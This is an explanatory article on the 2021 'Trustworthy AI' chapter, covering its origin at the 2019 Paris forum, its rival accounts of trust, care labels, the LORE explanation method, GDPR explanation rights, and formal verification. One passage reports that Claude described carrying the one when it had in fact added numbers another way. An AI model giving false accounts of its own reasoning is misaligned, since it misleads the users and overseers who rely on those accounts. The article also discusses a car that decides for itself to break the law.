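# "Trustworthy AI" (2021) by Chatila, Dignum, Fisher, Giannotti, Morik, Russell and Yeung: Its Origin and Its Arguments

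## What is the "Trustworthy AI" chapter, and how did it come out of the 2019 Paris forum?

"Trustworthy AI" is a 27-page survey chapter that seven researchers published in 2021. Drawing on computer science, robotics and law, they ask what it would take for people to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) with good reason. It is the second chapter of *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*, edited by Bertrand Braunschweig and Malik Ghallab. Braunschweig worked at the computing institute Inria and Ghallab at the national research centre CNRS, both French public research bodies.

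Chatila, Dignum, Fisher and colleagues begin by criticising machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of taking them from a programmer. In their abstract, they call these methods opaque, prone to bias and capable of plainly wrong answers. They add that a system may optimise an objective that does not match the values people had in mind when they chose it. To remedy these problems, they propose properties such as transparency, explainability, verifiability and safety, on which they think governments and companies could base rules.

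Each of the main sections of "Trustworthy AI" has one named author, and the sections differ on some points, including what trust is. This is partly because the chapter came out of the 2019 Paris forum.

### The forum of October 2019

The Global Forum on AI for Humanity met in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. President Emmanuel Macron had announced it about a year earlier. In an interview with CNRS Le Journal, *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, Ghallab, who organised the forum with Braunschweig, gave figures of close to 450 participants from 24 countries and about 150 speakers, most of them academics, with some people from industry, civil society and government. He described two strands of work, one on using AI for problems such as health, poverty and education, and the other on the risks of AI and how to contain them.

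The forum also had a diplomatic purpose, which was to give a new international body of AI experts a starting point. France and Canada had been working to create this body since June 2018, and the G7 governments backed the plan at the Biarritz summit of August 2019 under the name Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Ghallab said the model for GPAI was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, though he expected GPAI to work differently. The forum's recommendations would serve as an initial agenda for GPAI's working groups, and a yearly GPAI assembly would then replace the forum.

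Macron closed the event with a speech. Andreas Dengel's institute, DFKI, reported in *Responsible development of KI* that the participants had agreed on the main points of a first position paper: an approach to AI based on human rights, the promotion of growth and well-being, and the protection of democratic institutions. These commitments are so general that probably no government at the table would have refused them.

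Geist (2019), a Canadian who attended, objected in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* that an invitation-only "global" forum had left out most of the world. He counted no speakers based in Africa or Latin America, and none in Asia outside Japan. He also noted that the large technology companies were almost absent, and that a panel on bias was followed by a panel of seven men. Honoris' *Global Forum on AI for Humanity* (2019) records an invitation to Khaled Ghedira, who ran an AI laboratory in Tunis, which slightly weakens the criticism. But Geist was writing about the speakers, and an invitation to take part does not show that Ghedira spoke. The chapter's authorship was similarly concentrated: six of its authors worked in Europe and the seventh in California.

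### From a session to a chapter

The chapter grew out of Session 1, on 29 October. ActuIA's *Le Global Forum on AI for Humanity se tient cette semaine* lists Raja Chatila and Virginia Dignum as the session's chairs and gives its French title, roughly "AI and reliability: cybersecurity, safety, privacy, intelligibility of AI techniques". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Bernhard Schölkopf meets French President Emmanuel Macron* quotes the English title, which begins with the chapter's name, "Trustworthy AI", and then lists the same four topics.

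The book's editors, Braunschweig and Ghallab, say that the organisers and moderators of the debates wrote it, and that each chapter draws together the talks and discussions of a session or workshop. Four of the seven people who wrote "Trustworthy AI" (Chatila, Dignum, Katharina Morik and Stuart Russell) sat on the forum's programme committee. Russell also co-chaired Session 7, on global challenges, and wrote its chapter with his co-chair, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. The editors do not explain how Michael Fisher, Fosca Giannotti and Karen Yeung came to join the other four.

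The focus changed between the session and the published chapter. According to ActuIA, the session's programme included the need for secure communication and data processing, and for ways to validate, certify and audit AI tools. The chapter gives neither cybersecurity nor privacy its own section and mentions them mainly in lists. It has separate sections on human rights and on the control of very capable machines, which the session description doesn't mention.

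| Author | Institution in the 2021 book | Field at the time | Question the section answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Dignum | Umeå University | Responsible AI | Why does society need trustworthy AI, and what is it? |
| Raja Chatila | Sorbonne University | Robotics, AI and ethics | What does it mean to trust a machine? |
| Katharina Morik | TU Dortmund University | Machine learning | Why do people find AI systems so hard to understand? |
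| Fosca Giannotti | CNR, Pisa | Data mining | How can people get usable reasons for an automated decision? |
| Michael Fisher | University of Manchester | Verification of autonomous systems | What evidence would show that an autonomous system will behave as it should? |
| Karen Yeung | University of Birmingham | Law and the governance of technology | Which ethical standards should bind AI, and who should enforce them? |
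| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Artificial intelligence | How could people keep control of machines more capable than themselves? |

Of the chapter's sections, Giannotti's is closest to its author's main research. She worked in Pisa on data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and coordinated a European research consortium called SoBigData. In its 2019 round, the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded her €2.5 million over five years for a project on explaining the decisions of opaque AI systems. Her laboratory, KDD Lab, announced the award in *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*.

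### The definition the chapter adopts

Dignum's opening section takes its definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission set up in 2018 with 52 members. The group published a first report in December of that year and its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. On its definition, trustworthy AI has to satisfy three conditions together:

- It is lawful, which means that it complies with all the laws and regulations that apply to it.
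- It is ethical, which means that it adheres to ethical principles and values.
- It is robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well.

The definition depends mostly on the middle condition, which is also the least definite. The group made it somewhat more specific by stressing four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. It also set out seven requirements. Chatila's section singles out two of them, transparency and accountability, because they call for institutions as well as engineering. Chatila and Dignum were both members of the group, as their biographies in ActuIA note. That may be why Dignum states its definition without arguing for it over any alternative.

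Dignum adds that the word "trustworthy" applies to the whole socio-technical system, meaning the software together with the people and organisations that build, run and use it, and never to the software alone. In her view, only the people in that system can take responsibility. She also warns that lists of requirements are not enough, since a requirement such as transparency has to take a different form in each setting.

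### Four accounts of trust

The expert group's definition is one of four accounts of trust in the chapter.

Chatila draws on the engineering notion of dependability, which a 2004 taxonomy by Algirdas Avizienis and three co-authors defines as the "delivery of service that can justifiably be trusted". By this standard, a toaster and an airliner should both do what their users expect, safely and for as long as they need it, and should do nothing the users did not know about. Chatila treats this as necessary but not sufficient. He argues that without standards, certification and audits, nothing guarantees that companies will apply the engineering methods to the products they sell.

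Fisher writes about autonomous systems, which make decisions without a person stepping in. He thinks trusting them requires more than trusting a simple device such as a toaster. Nobody can list in advance every situation such a system will meet and prescribe the right response to each. He therefore splits trustworthiness into reliability, which is whether the system will always work, and beneficiality, his own term for whether it will always do what people would like, including when it is out of their direct control.

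Russell writes that people trust a machine if and only if they "have good reason to believe it will act in ways beneficial to" them. He means this test to hold however capable machines become. To meet it, he proposes building machines that pursue human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are.

For most products the four accounts agree. A car whose brakes fail at random is not robust, dependable or reliable, and nobody has good reason to expect benefit from it. The harder cases are systems that work well but raise doubts about what they do, whom they do it for, or how anyone knows.

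Russell supplies one such case, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Suppose one of them runs without interruption, keeps its data secure, breaks no law and predicts with great accuracy which posts users will click on. An engineer could call it dependable, unless it harms users badly enough to count as catastrophic, the threshold in the definition of safety that Chatila uses. Russell would not trust it, because its objective is clicks, which are a poor stand-in for what people care about. Whether it is trustworthy on Fisher's account depends on whose wishes count, since the system does what the company wants but may not do what users want. Fisher writes "we" throughout and does not say who that is.

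An action can also be illegal but beneficial. A self-driving car might break the speed limit on an empty road to get a badly injured passenger to hospital. Unless the law makes an exception for emergencies, the car fails the first condition of the expert group's definition, lawfulness. Yet the passenger gets what he wants, and by ordinary standards the outcome is good. Fisher and Russell could both count the car as trustworthy. A lawyer might reply that people can trust cars on public roads only if the cars obey rules that everyone knows, and that a machine that decides for itself when to break the law is worse to have around, even if it is usually right. That seems a serious reply, but it is an argument about the benefits of obeying the law, so it does not make lawfulness a separate requirement for trust in the way the definition does.

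Russell and the expert group also differ on evidence. A diagnostic program might have been right about a hundred thousand patients even though no one can follow how it works. Russell asks only for good reason to believe, and that record seems to provide one, at least for patients similar to those already seen. The expert group stresses explainability as an ethical principle, so the program's opacity would count against it however well it performed. Chatila leans toward the expert group's view. He names the lack of explanations as an important cause of lower trust, and he wants a provable level of robustness and safety.

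These cases reflect a disagreement about what people are trusting. Dignum says it cannot be the artefact, while Russell speaks without hesitation of trusting a machine. The difference is largely one of wording when a company can repair or withdraw its product. It becomes a real difference if a machine is so capable that no organisation could correct it, which is the situation Russell worries about. Dignum's account offers little help there because it relies on people being able to take responsibility for the whole. Russell's account, however, doesn't do much for a bank customer who wants to know whom to complain to. The chapter does not reconcile its four accounts, and its short joint conclusion is about the need for countries to agree on how to govern AI.

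### What became of the partnership

GPAI was supposed to be where such agreement would begin. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020, with centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy states. It began with four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Braunschweig and Ghallab matched the book's chapters to these groups by topic and assigned "Trustworthy AI" to responsible AI and to innovation, but this doesn't show that the groups used the chapter. GPAI's experts held their first plenary meeting in early December 2020, the month that the editors signed their preface, so the published book came too late to shape the initial agenda, though the talks in Paris may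 have done so.

The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement, according to an OECD governance paper (2024). At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI into what the OECD (2024) called an integrated partnership. It kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries.

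By 2026 it had grown slightly, to 46 member countries and the European Union, with more than 500 affiliated experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Governments approve the work programme and endorse the policy papers. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups can attend the plenary as non-voting observers. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI and pay €20,000 a year.

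This body fits some of the hopes of 2019 better than others. It brings governments and researchers together, and ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026 to review projects on computing capacity, AI agents and tools for trustworthy AI, according to OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The editors had also written of like-minded countries that share democratic values, a description that Saudi Arabia, which joined with Malta that month, does not easily fit. Geist's complaint about geography also still has some force, because Senegal is the only African member listed, and South Africa, which backed the plan at Biarritz, is absent.

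On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation similar to GPAI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in that city. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that its aims are AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, which is close to the vocabulary of the 2019 Paris forum. Ethiopia is a founding member and does not belong to GPAI.

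*Trustworthy AI* has a modest 38 citations in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, according to its entry in the repository of the Scuola Normale Superiore, a university in Pisa.

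## What does the chapter ask of explanations, and do they deliver it?

Katharina Morik and Fosca Giannotti wrote the chapter's two sections on understanding AI systems and reached opposing practical conclusions. Morik thinks most people will never understand the systems they use and should get tested guarantees instead, while Giannotti thinks people should not adopt a decision tool unless it can explain its output.

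### Morik's care labels

Morik's main example is the advertisements beside search results. At least four systems, all using machine learning, help choose them: the search engine, an auction that sells the space separately for each query, a buyer that bids on behalf of several brands, and the brands' own marketing systems. The buyer uses one program to estimate how likely the user is to click and another to set the bid, while the brands adjust their wording and pictures based on what has won before. A full explanation of one advertisement would have to cover how all these programs responded to one another.

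A short explanation can mislead. If a site tells a user that she sees an advertisement because similar people clicked on it, she will probably think of shared interests or a shared town. Morik points out that the program may have represented each person as a list of a thousand weighted numbers and measured the angle between two lists. Some methods for grouping users give different results when run twice on the same data.

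Understanding a system at this level takes training in statistics and optimisation, which most people don't have, though they use smartphones every day without it. Morik therefore proposes "care labels", modelled on the washing instructions in clothes, from which buyers could learn how a program behaves without needing any interest in AI.

Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021), in *Yes We Care!*, worked out what such a label would contain. One half grades a method from A to D on its proven properties, such as whether its errors have a known limit. The other half reports on a particular program running on a particular machine. Software feeds the program artificial data with known answers, checks whether the results stay within the proven limits, and measures time, memory and energy. The researchers tried this on Markov random fields, which are statistical models of how many quantities depend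 on one another. One algorithm computes the probabilities in such a model exactly but slowly, and another approximates them much faster. Ten experts voted on the grades, giving the exact algorithm an A for reliability and the fast one a D because its error has no known limit, and a customer could use these grades without knowing what a Markov random field is.

This was a favourable example, because researchers have studied these models for decades. Morik concedes in the chapter that such limits are not always available for deep neural networks. *The Care Label Concept* (2021) covers deep networks with robustness tests, but a test shows only how a network behaved on the inputs tried. The labels therefore give their weakest guarantees for deep networks, which people find hardest to understand.

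In 2025 the labels were still prototypes. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about a newer version that looks like the energy label on a refrigerator. Raphael Fischer had worked on the care labels with Morik, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers, so the interviewees may have been kinder than strangers would be. They liked being able to compare models at a glance, but some misread the scores. One took "robustness", which here means resistance to deliberately altered inputs, to mean that the model rarely hallucinates. They disagreed about who should issue the labels, and nearly half worried that an authority might be biased or open to bribes.

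The 2025 labels also prominently show accuracy, which Morik and colleagues had deliberately left off theirs because it depends on the data, so a method that does well on one problem may do badly on another. Including accuracy makes the labels more useful for choosing a model, but further from the guarantees Morik had in mind.

### Giannotti's argument

Giannotti starts from the point that a doctor or judge who uses an AI tool remains responsible for the outcome. She concludes that people should measure the quality of the final decision, not just the accuracy of the tool. She argues that the joint decision should be better than the one either the person or the machine would have made alone.

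Giannotti thinks people need reasons they can use, and different people need different reasons. Someone whom a bank has turned down wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, whether she can contest the decision and what she could do differently. An engineer wants to know whether the system works as designed, and a regulator whether it complies with the law. Giannotti describes the problem as separating the details that decision makers can safely ignore from those they must know. She concludes that predictive tools that do not provide explanations "should simply not be adopted".

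This last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If the quality of the joint decision is what counts, researchers have to find out by experiment whether explanations improve it, and an unexplained tool that led to better decisions would meet Giannotti's own standard. Medicine has often worked this way. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Morik's customers, who want to use a model as they use a washing machine, rely on the model in the same way.

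Giannotti could reply that evidence from one group of patients may not apply to the next. In a later interview with Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation for responsible innovation, she gives the example of a program that learned to recognise suspicious marks from pictures of light skin only. But the doctor in this case needs to know about the training data and the error rates on darker skin, and an explanation of a single diagnosis might reveal neither.

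Her case is stronger for the people affected by a decision. Even if a bank's model predicts defaults very well, an applicant can object that it counts something it should not, such as a postcode. Showing that the model is accurate would not answer that objection. So people seem to need the reasons for a decision in order to contest it, though they can often rely on a tool without being given reasons.

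### How LORE explains a refused loan

Giannotti distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Post-hoc explanation reconstructs the logic of a finished black box from outside, while explanation by design means building a model that people can follow in the first place. Her group has worked mostly on post-hoc methods, above all LORE, which she introduced with Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). They assume that a black box may behave simply near any one case even if its overall logic is very complicated.

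Suppose a bank's black box refuses a woman who earns €1,800 a month, has been in her job for six months and wants to borrow €12,000. With the settings that Guidotti and colleagues used, LORE would proceed as follows:

1. It makes 500 copies of her application and alters them over ten rounds, swapping values between copies and replacing some at random. This is a genetic algorithm, so the copies with the best scores survive each round. A copy scores 1 if the black box refuses it too, plus its closeness to the original on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 1 if it is identical to the original. A refused copy at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A granted copy at the same distance scores 0.9, and an exact duplicate scores 1.
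2. It repeats the process, this time rewarding copies that the black box grants. Together the two runs produce about 1,000 imaginary applicants who resemble the woman, roughly half of them refused and half granted. The black box has labelled every one.
3. It fits a decision tree to these applicants. Say the tree splits first on income. For people earning €2,000 or less, it grants loans of up to €8,000 and refuses larger ones. For people earning more, it grants the loan after a year in the job and refuses it before.
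4. It reads the woman's own path off the tree: with an income of at most €2,000 and a loan above €8,000, refuse. Then it looks for the branch that ends in "grant" and requires the fewest changes. Borrowing €8,000 takes one change. Earning more and staying in the job for a year would take two, so LORE drops that option.

The woman receives the rule and a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have granted a loan of €8,000. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, would pick neighbouring cases at random, fit a linear model to them and give her a weight for each feature. Guidotti and colleagues argue that such weights are harder to follow than a rule and give only a rough idea of what would reverse the decision.

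Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, credit and criminal risk. Its trees gave the same answer as the black box on the original case about 96% of the time. But when they fed the counterfactual case back to the black box, the decision flipped as predicted only about 59% of the time. Other ways of generating neighbours did worse, at 35% to 50%. Even with LORE, then, the woman might well apply again for €8,000 and be refused. Much of the gap between 96% and 59% probably arises because the counterfactual case lies just across the tree's boundary, where small errors in the tree matter most.

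A single change may also be impossible to make. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate LORE with a criminal risk score, where the counterfactual for an African-American defendant is that the prediction would change if the defendant were Native American. The defendant can't act on this, but a regulator would want to know it. The group has since added constraints to keep the suggested changes feasible, according to *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the European Union's CORDIS record of Giannotti's research project.

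The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead. She adds that simple models are often just as accurate when the data are in a table with meaningful columns. Her example is a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

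Rudin's objection applies fully to LORE, since Guidotti and colleagues designed it for tables of this kind. A bank that can choose its model should probably try a simple one first. Post-hoc methods are still useful to people who cannot replace the model, such as a court that wants to examine a bank's system. Giannotti asks researchers to work on both approaches.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

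The tests of LORE compared one program with another and involved no human readers. A few years later, Giannotti's group tested a related method for medical records on people. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read the histories of two patients and estimated the chance that each patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the AI's prediction for both patients, with an explanation for only one of them, and estimated again.

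Panigutti and colleagues measured the "weight of advice", which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the AI's answer, divided by the initial gap between the two. If a nurse raises her estimate of the chance of a heart attack from 40% to 60% after the AI predicts one, which counts as 100%, she has moved 20 points out of a possible 60, a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). So at least half of the participants ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to participants' confidence, their stated trust or their intention to use the system. Many disliked the explanation, and one doctor said it made deciding "a lengthy and arduous process".

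The experiment shows that explanations can make people take advice, but it cannot show that they make people decide better, because Panigutti and colleagues had picked only patients for whom the AI was right. A nurse who followed all advice would have scored as well as one who could tell good advice from bad. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that participants relied on an explanation they thought poor, which may be a sign of over-reliance. In her interview, Giannotti reads the group's trials as a sign that explanations preserve people's critical sense, but showing this would require a trial in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

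Giannotti's full standard is that a person and an AI should make a better decision together than either would alone. In 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the finding about explanations has held up fairly well in later work.

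In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so participants with its help did about as well as the AI, but no better. These figures include a group that got no explanation, so they don't show that explanations caused the improvement.

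Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation to test whether participants were reading, and 87% of those shown the explanation missed the instruction. They had little reason to read on, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen. But if people read explanations only when they disagree with the AI, explanations will not help them catch the mistakes they share with it.

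Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, another got scores for the importance of each feature, a third saw a single counterfactual house, and a fourth saw counterfactual ranges, such as a span of floor areas that would change the prediction. Only the people who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who had no explanation. They also handed the decision to the AI more often, but only when they had all the information about the house. The result is promising for LORE, whose counterfactual rules are also stated as ranges.

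Röber and colleagues also tested more directly whether people understood the model, however, by asking participants to predict the AI's output for new houses, and no group did significantly better than the others. People who relied on the AI made smaller errors than people who relied on their own judgment, so greater reliance helped in this study, but it would have done harm with a worse AI.

### ChatGPT and the limits of LORE

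LORE works only on a black box that gives one of a few possible answers about a row in a table. A chatbot writes open-ended text, so there is no single "other side" of the decision to look for. In their 2023 talk *The individual and social dimensions of human-centered AI*, Giannotti and Pedreschi called ChatGPT "surely human-like" and left open whether it was human-centred.

She was blunter in the interview with Fondazione Giannino Bassetti. It is undated, but it must be from between late 2023 and the summer of 2024, because she mentions the White House's order on AI of October 2023 and a UNESCO launch "last September". She said that models like ChatGPT were for now too complex for anyone to explain why they produced a given output, and that the large companies had no interest in opening the black box. She called it irresponsible to have put these models on the market, and warned that society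 might not adopt generative AI.

The warning about adoption proved wrong. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. People evidently adopt tools that cannot reliably explain their answers, though this doesn't show that doing so is wise.

Her claim about explanation has held up better, with exceptions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Here a large company explained an output and confirmed the explanation by experiment. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the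 prompts they tried.

They also found that a model's own account of its reasoning can be false. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. A user who asks a chatbot for its reasons may therefore get a plausible but false explanation, much as Morik feared.

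According to CORDIS, Giannotti's own project instead extended LORE from tables to images and time series, and built ILLUME, a tool that approximates a whole black box and then explains single cases. The project's report for November 2024 to September 2025 lists about 150 publications and does not mention large language models. According to the report, more than 200 health professionals took part in the project's trials, compared with 28 in the 2022 analysis.

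### The legal right to an explanation

Giannotti also appeals to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which she says contains a "right of explanation". She cites three provisions that require organisations making automated decisions about people to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for the information.

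When she wrote, lawyers disagreed over whether these provisions entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that they do not. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding, and organisations give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before they decide anything, so the notices can describe the system only in general terms. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. By 2023 Giannotti's group was more cautious than her section had been. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, describes the existence of the right as a matter of academic debate.

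The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every computing step is sufficient. The Court added that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

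The Court's suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation, so the ruling favours the kind of output LORE produces. But the explanation has to be true of the system that made the decision, and LORE's counterfactuals often were not. A bank could easily fix this by running the altered application through its own black box before giving the customer an explanation.

These GDPR provisions cover decisions that a machine makes alone, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. Giannotti's central case, a professional who takes advice from a tool and keeps the responsibility, mostly falls outside them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and the courts. If such a decision has legal or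 similarly serious effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably do so by stating the tool's score and what else the recruiter considered, without reconstructing the tool's logic. Article 86 does not cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk under a separate part of the Act that deals with regulated products such as medical devices.

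## Can anyone prove that an AI system will do what people want?

Engineers can prove some things about how some AI systems make decisions, but nobody can yet prove that a system will do what people want. Chatila, Fisher and Russell each deal with part of the problem.

### Dependability and proof

Chatila begins with what engineers already demand of critical software. He lists the properties that they group under dependability:

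- **Availability:** the system is ready to give correct service.
- **Reliability:** it goes on giving correct service.
- **Safety:** it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment.
- **Confidentiality:** it discloses nothing without authorisation.
- **Integrity:** nobody can alter it improperly.
- **Maintainability:** people can modify and repair it.
- **Security:** it is available to authorised users only, and has both confidentiality and integrity.

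The aircraft industry and electricity network operators use well-developed methods for securing these properties. Chatila complains that developers of learning systems have largely ignored these methods. A learning system relies on millions of parameters with no explicit causal link to its results, and it can be very accurate on average yet completely wrong about a particular case. He cites a 2019 study in which image classifiers were easily fooled by familiar objects in unusual poses.

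The list depends on someone being able to define "correct service". That is fairly easy for a power grid but much harder for a robot in a stranger's kitchen, so Fisher asks about beneficiality as well as reliability.

Where safety is at stake, Fisher wants proof as well as tests. Testers try a small selection of scenarios, and with a complex autonomous system they often cannot measure what share of the possible scenarios they have covered. Formal verification covers every possible scenario, but Fisher admits that it takes a lot of design work and computing, and that engineers have to simplify real situations before they can prove anything about them.

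How much they can prove depends on how the system makes its decisions. Fisher distinguishes four kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Who in effect makes the decisions | What engineers can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic: follows a fixed sequence of steps | The original programmer | The code, by formal proof |
| Trained: learns from examples before use | Whoever chose the examples | Mostly its behaviour in tests, since proof is very difficult and often impossible |
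| Adaptive: goes on learning from its surroundings | The environment | Its behaviour, by testing or approximation |
| Fully autonomous: decides from its own goals and beliefs | The software | The way it decides, by formal proof |

The fully autonomous system Fisher has in mind is easier to verify than the trained one because it keeps explicit lists of its goals and beliefs and chooses actions by rules that an engineer can read. A "belief" here is just an entry in a list, such as "there is an obstacle ahead".

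### Proving that an aircraft will try to avoid a collision

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) propose verifying the choices such a program makes given its beliefs, but not the effects of those choices. Their software runs the program on every combination of information it might receive and reports any run that breaks a stated rule.

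Louise Dennis gives a simple example in a later paper, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so the software has four cases to check. If the programmer has mistakenly given the path rule priority, the robot will drive on when it detects both, and the software will find that case. Dennis says such errors are typical of those the method finds.

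Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied the method to a program that flies a simulated aircraft. One of the properties they proved was, in slightly shortened form:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇ B emergencyAvoid)

B means that the program believes something, □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". So whenever the program believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will believe, then or later, that it has switched to emergency avoidance.

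The formula requires less than a passenger would want. It sets no deadline, so a program that switched a minute too late would still satisfy it. It also leaves out the direction of the turn, although the rules of the air require pilots to turn right when two aircraft meet head-on. Webster and colleagues used this formula for three rules and assumed that a separate route planner would handle the details. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an article also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, translated the head-on rule differently, requiring the program to believe that it is heading right. Both translations are reasonable, but proving that a program satisfies one doesn't prove that it satisfies the other.

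The more serious limit is that the proof does not guarantee that the program's beliefs are correct. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the program never forms the belief and does nothing, so the aircraft can still collide even though the program satisfies the formula. Webster and colleagues assumed accurate sensors. To prove that a rescue robot would actually find a person in a collapsed building, Dennis and colleagues also had to assume that its sensors and motors worked and that the person stayed still.

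Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the approach by comparing it with how we judge people. We call a driver careful if she considered the information she had and made the safest choice she could see. They also think a machine that knowingly chooses a dangerous action is worse than one that does so by mistake, and their method can distinguish the two. This helps in assigning blame and deciding what to repair, but the safety of people in the other aircraft also depends on whether the machine's beliefs are accurate. They treat accuracy as a separate question that requires other methods.

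Dennis's partial remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system is running. For a cruise control program, she assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe. This assumption cut the time for one proof from 32 minutes to eight. She then removed the part of the program that stopped drivers from accelerating dangerously. The weakened program still passed under the assumption, but was no longer correct without it. When a simulated driver broke the assumption, the monitor raised a warning. Dennis doesn't settle what the car should do next, but she mentions handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode.

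### Language models and cheaper proofs

Developers now build many AI agents on language models. In Fisher's scheme these are trained systems, even though they choose their own steps towards a goal. A language model has no list of beliefs for the software to go through. It can write out its reasons, but they may be false, as when Claude claimed to have carried the one while adding. The reasons an engineer checks might therefore have little to do with the decision.

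The same division of labour can be used with language models. In Dennis's designs, a small program that engineers can verify controls parts that they cannot verify in the same way, such as image classifiers. A company that lets a language model pay its invoices could put a small program between the model and the bank. The program would release a payment only if a manager had approved it, and an engineer could prove that it would follow this rule whatever the model wrote. The proof would not show that the manager had read the invoice, or that the model had described it accurately. The method also works only for actions that somebody can define in advance, so it would be hard to apply to an instruction such as "never give harmful advice".

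Proof is probably coming to require less computation, but it required a lot when Dennis and colleagues checked a program for steering a satellite. With thrusters that could not fail, checking one property took 33 states (distinct situations the checking software has to examine) and ten seconds. When any of three thrusters could break, a similar property took 16,609 states and 79 minutes. The check also found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed, such as having no plan for a thruster that breaks again after a repair.

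They note that engineers can also prove such properties by deduction, which gives more general results but takes a long time and requires highly skilled users. AI can now supply much of that skill. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, some with computer-checked proofs.

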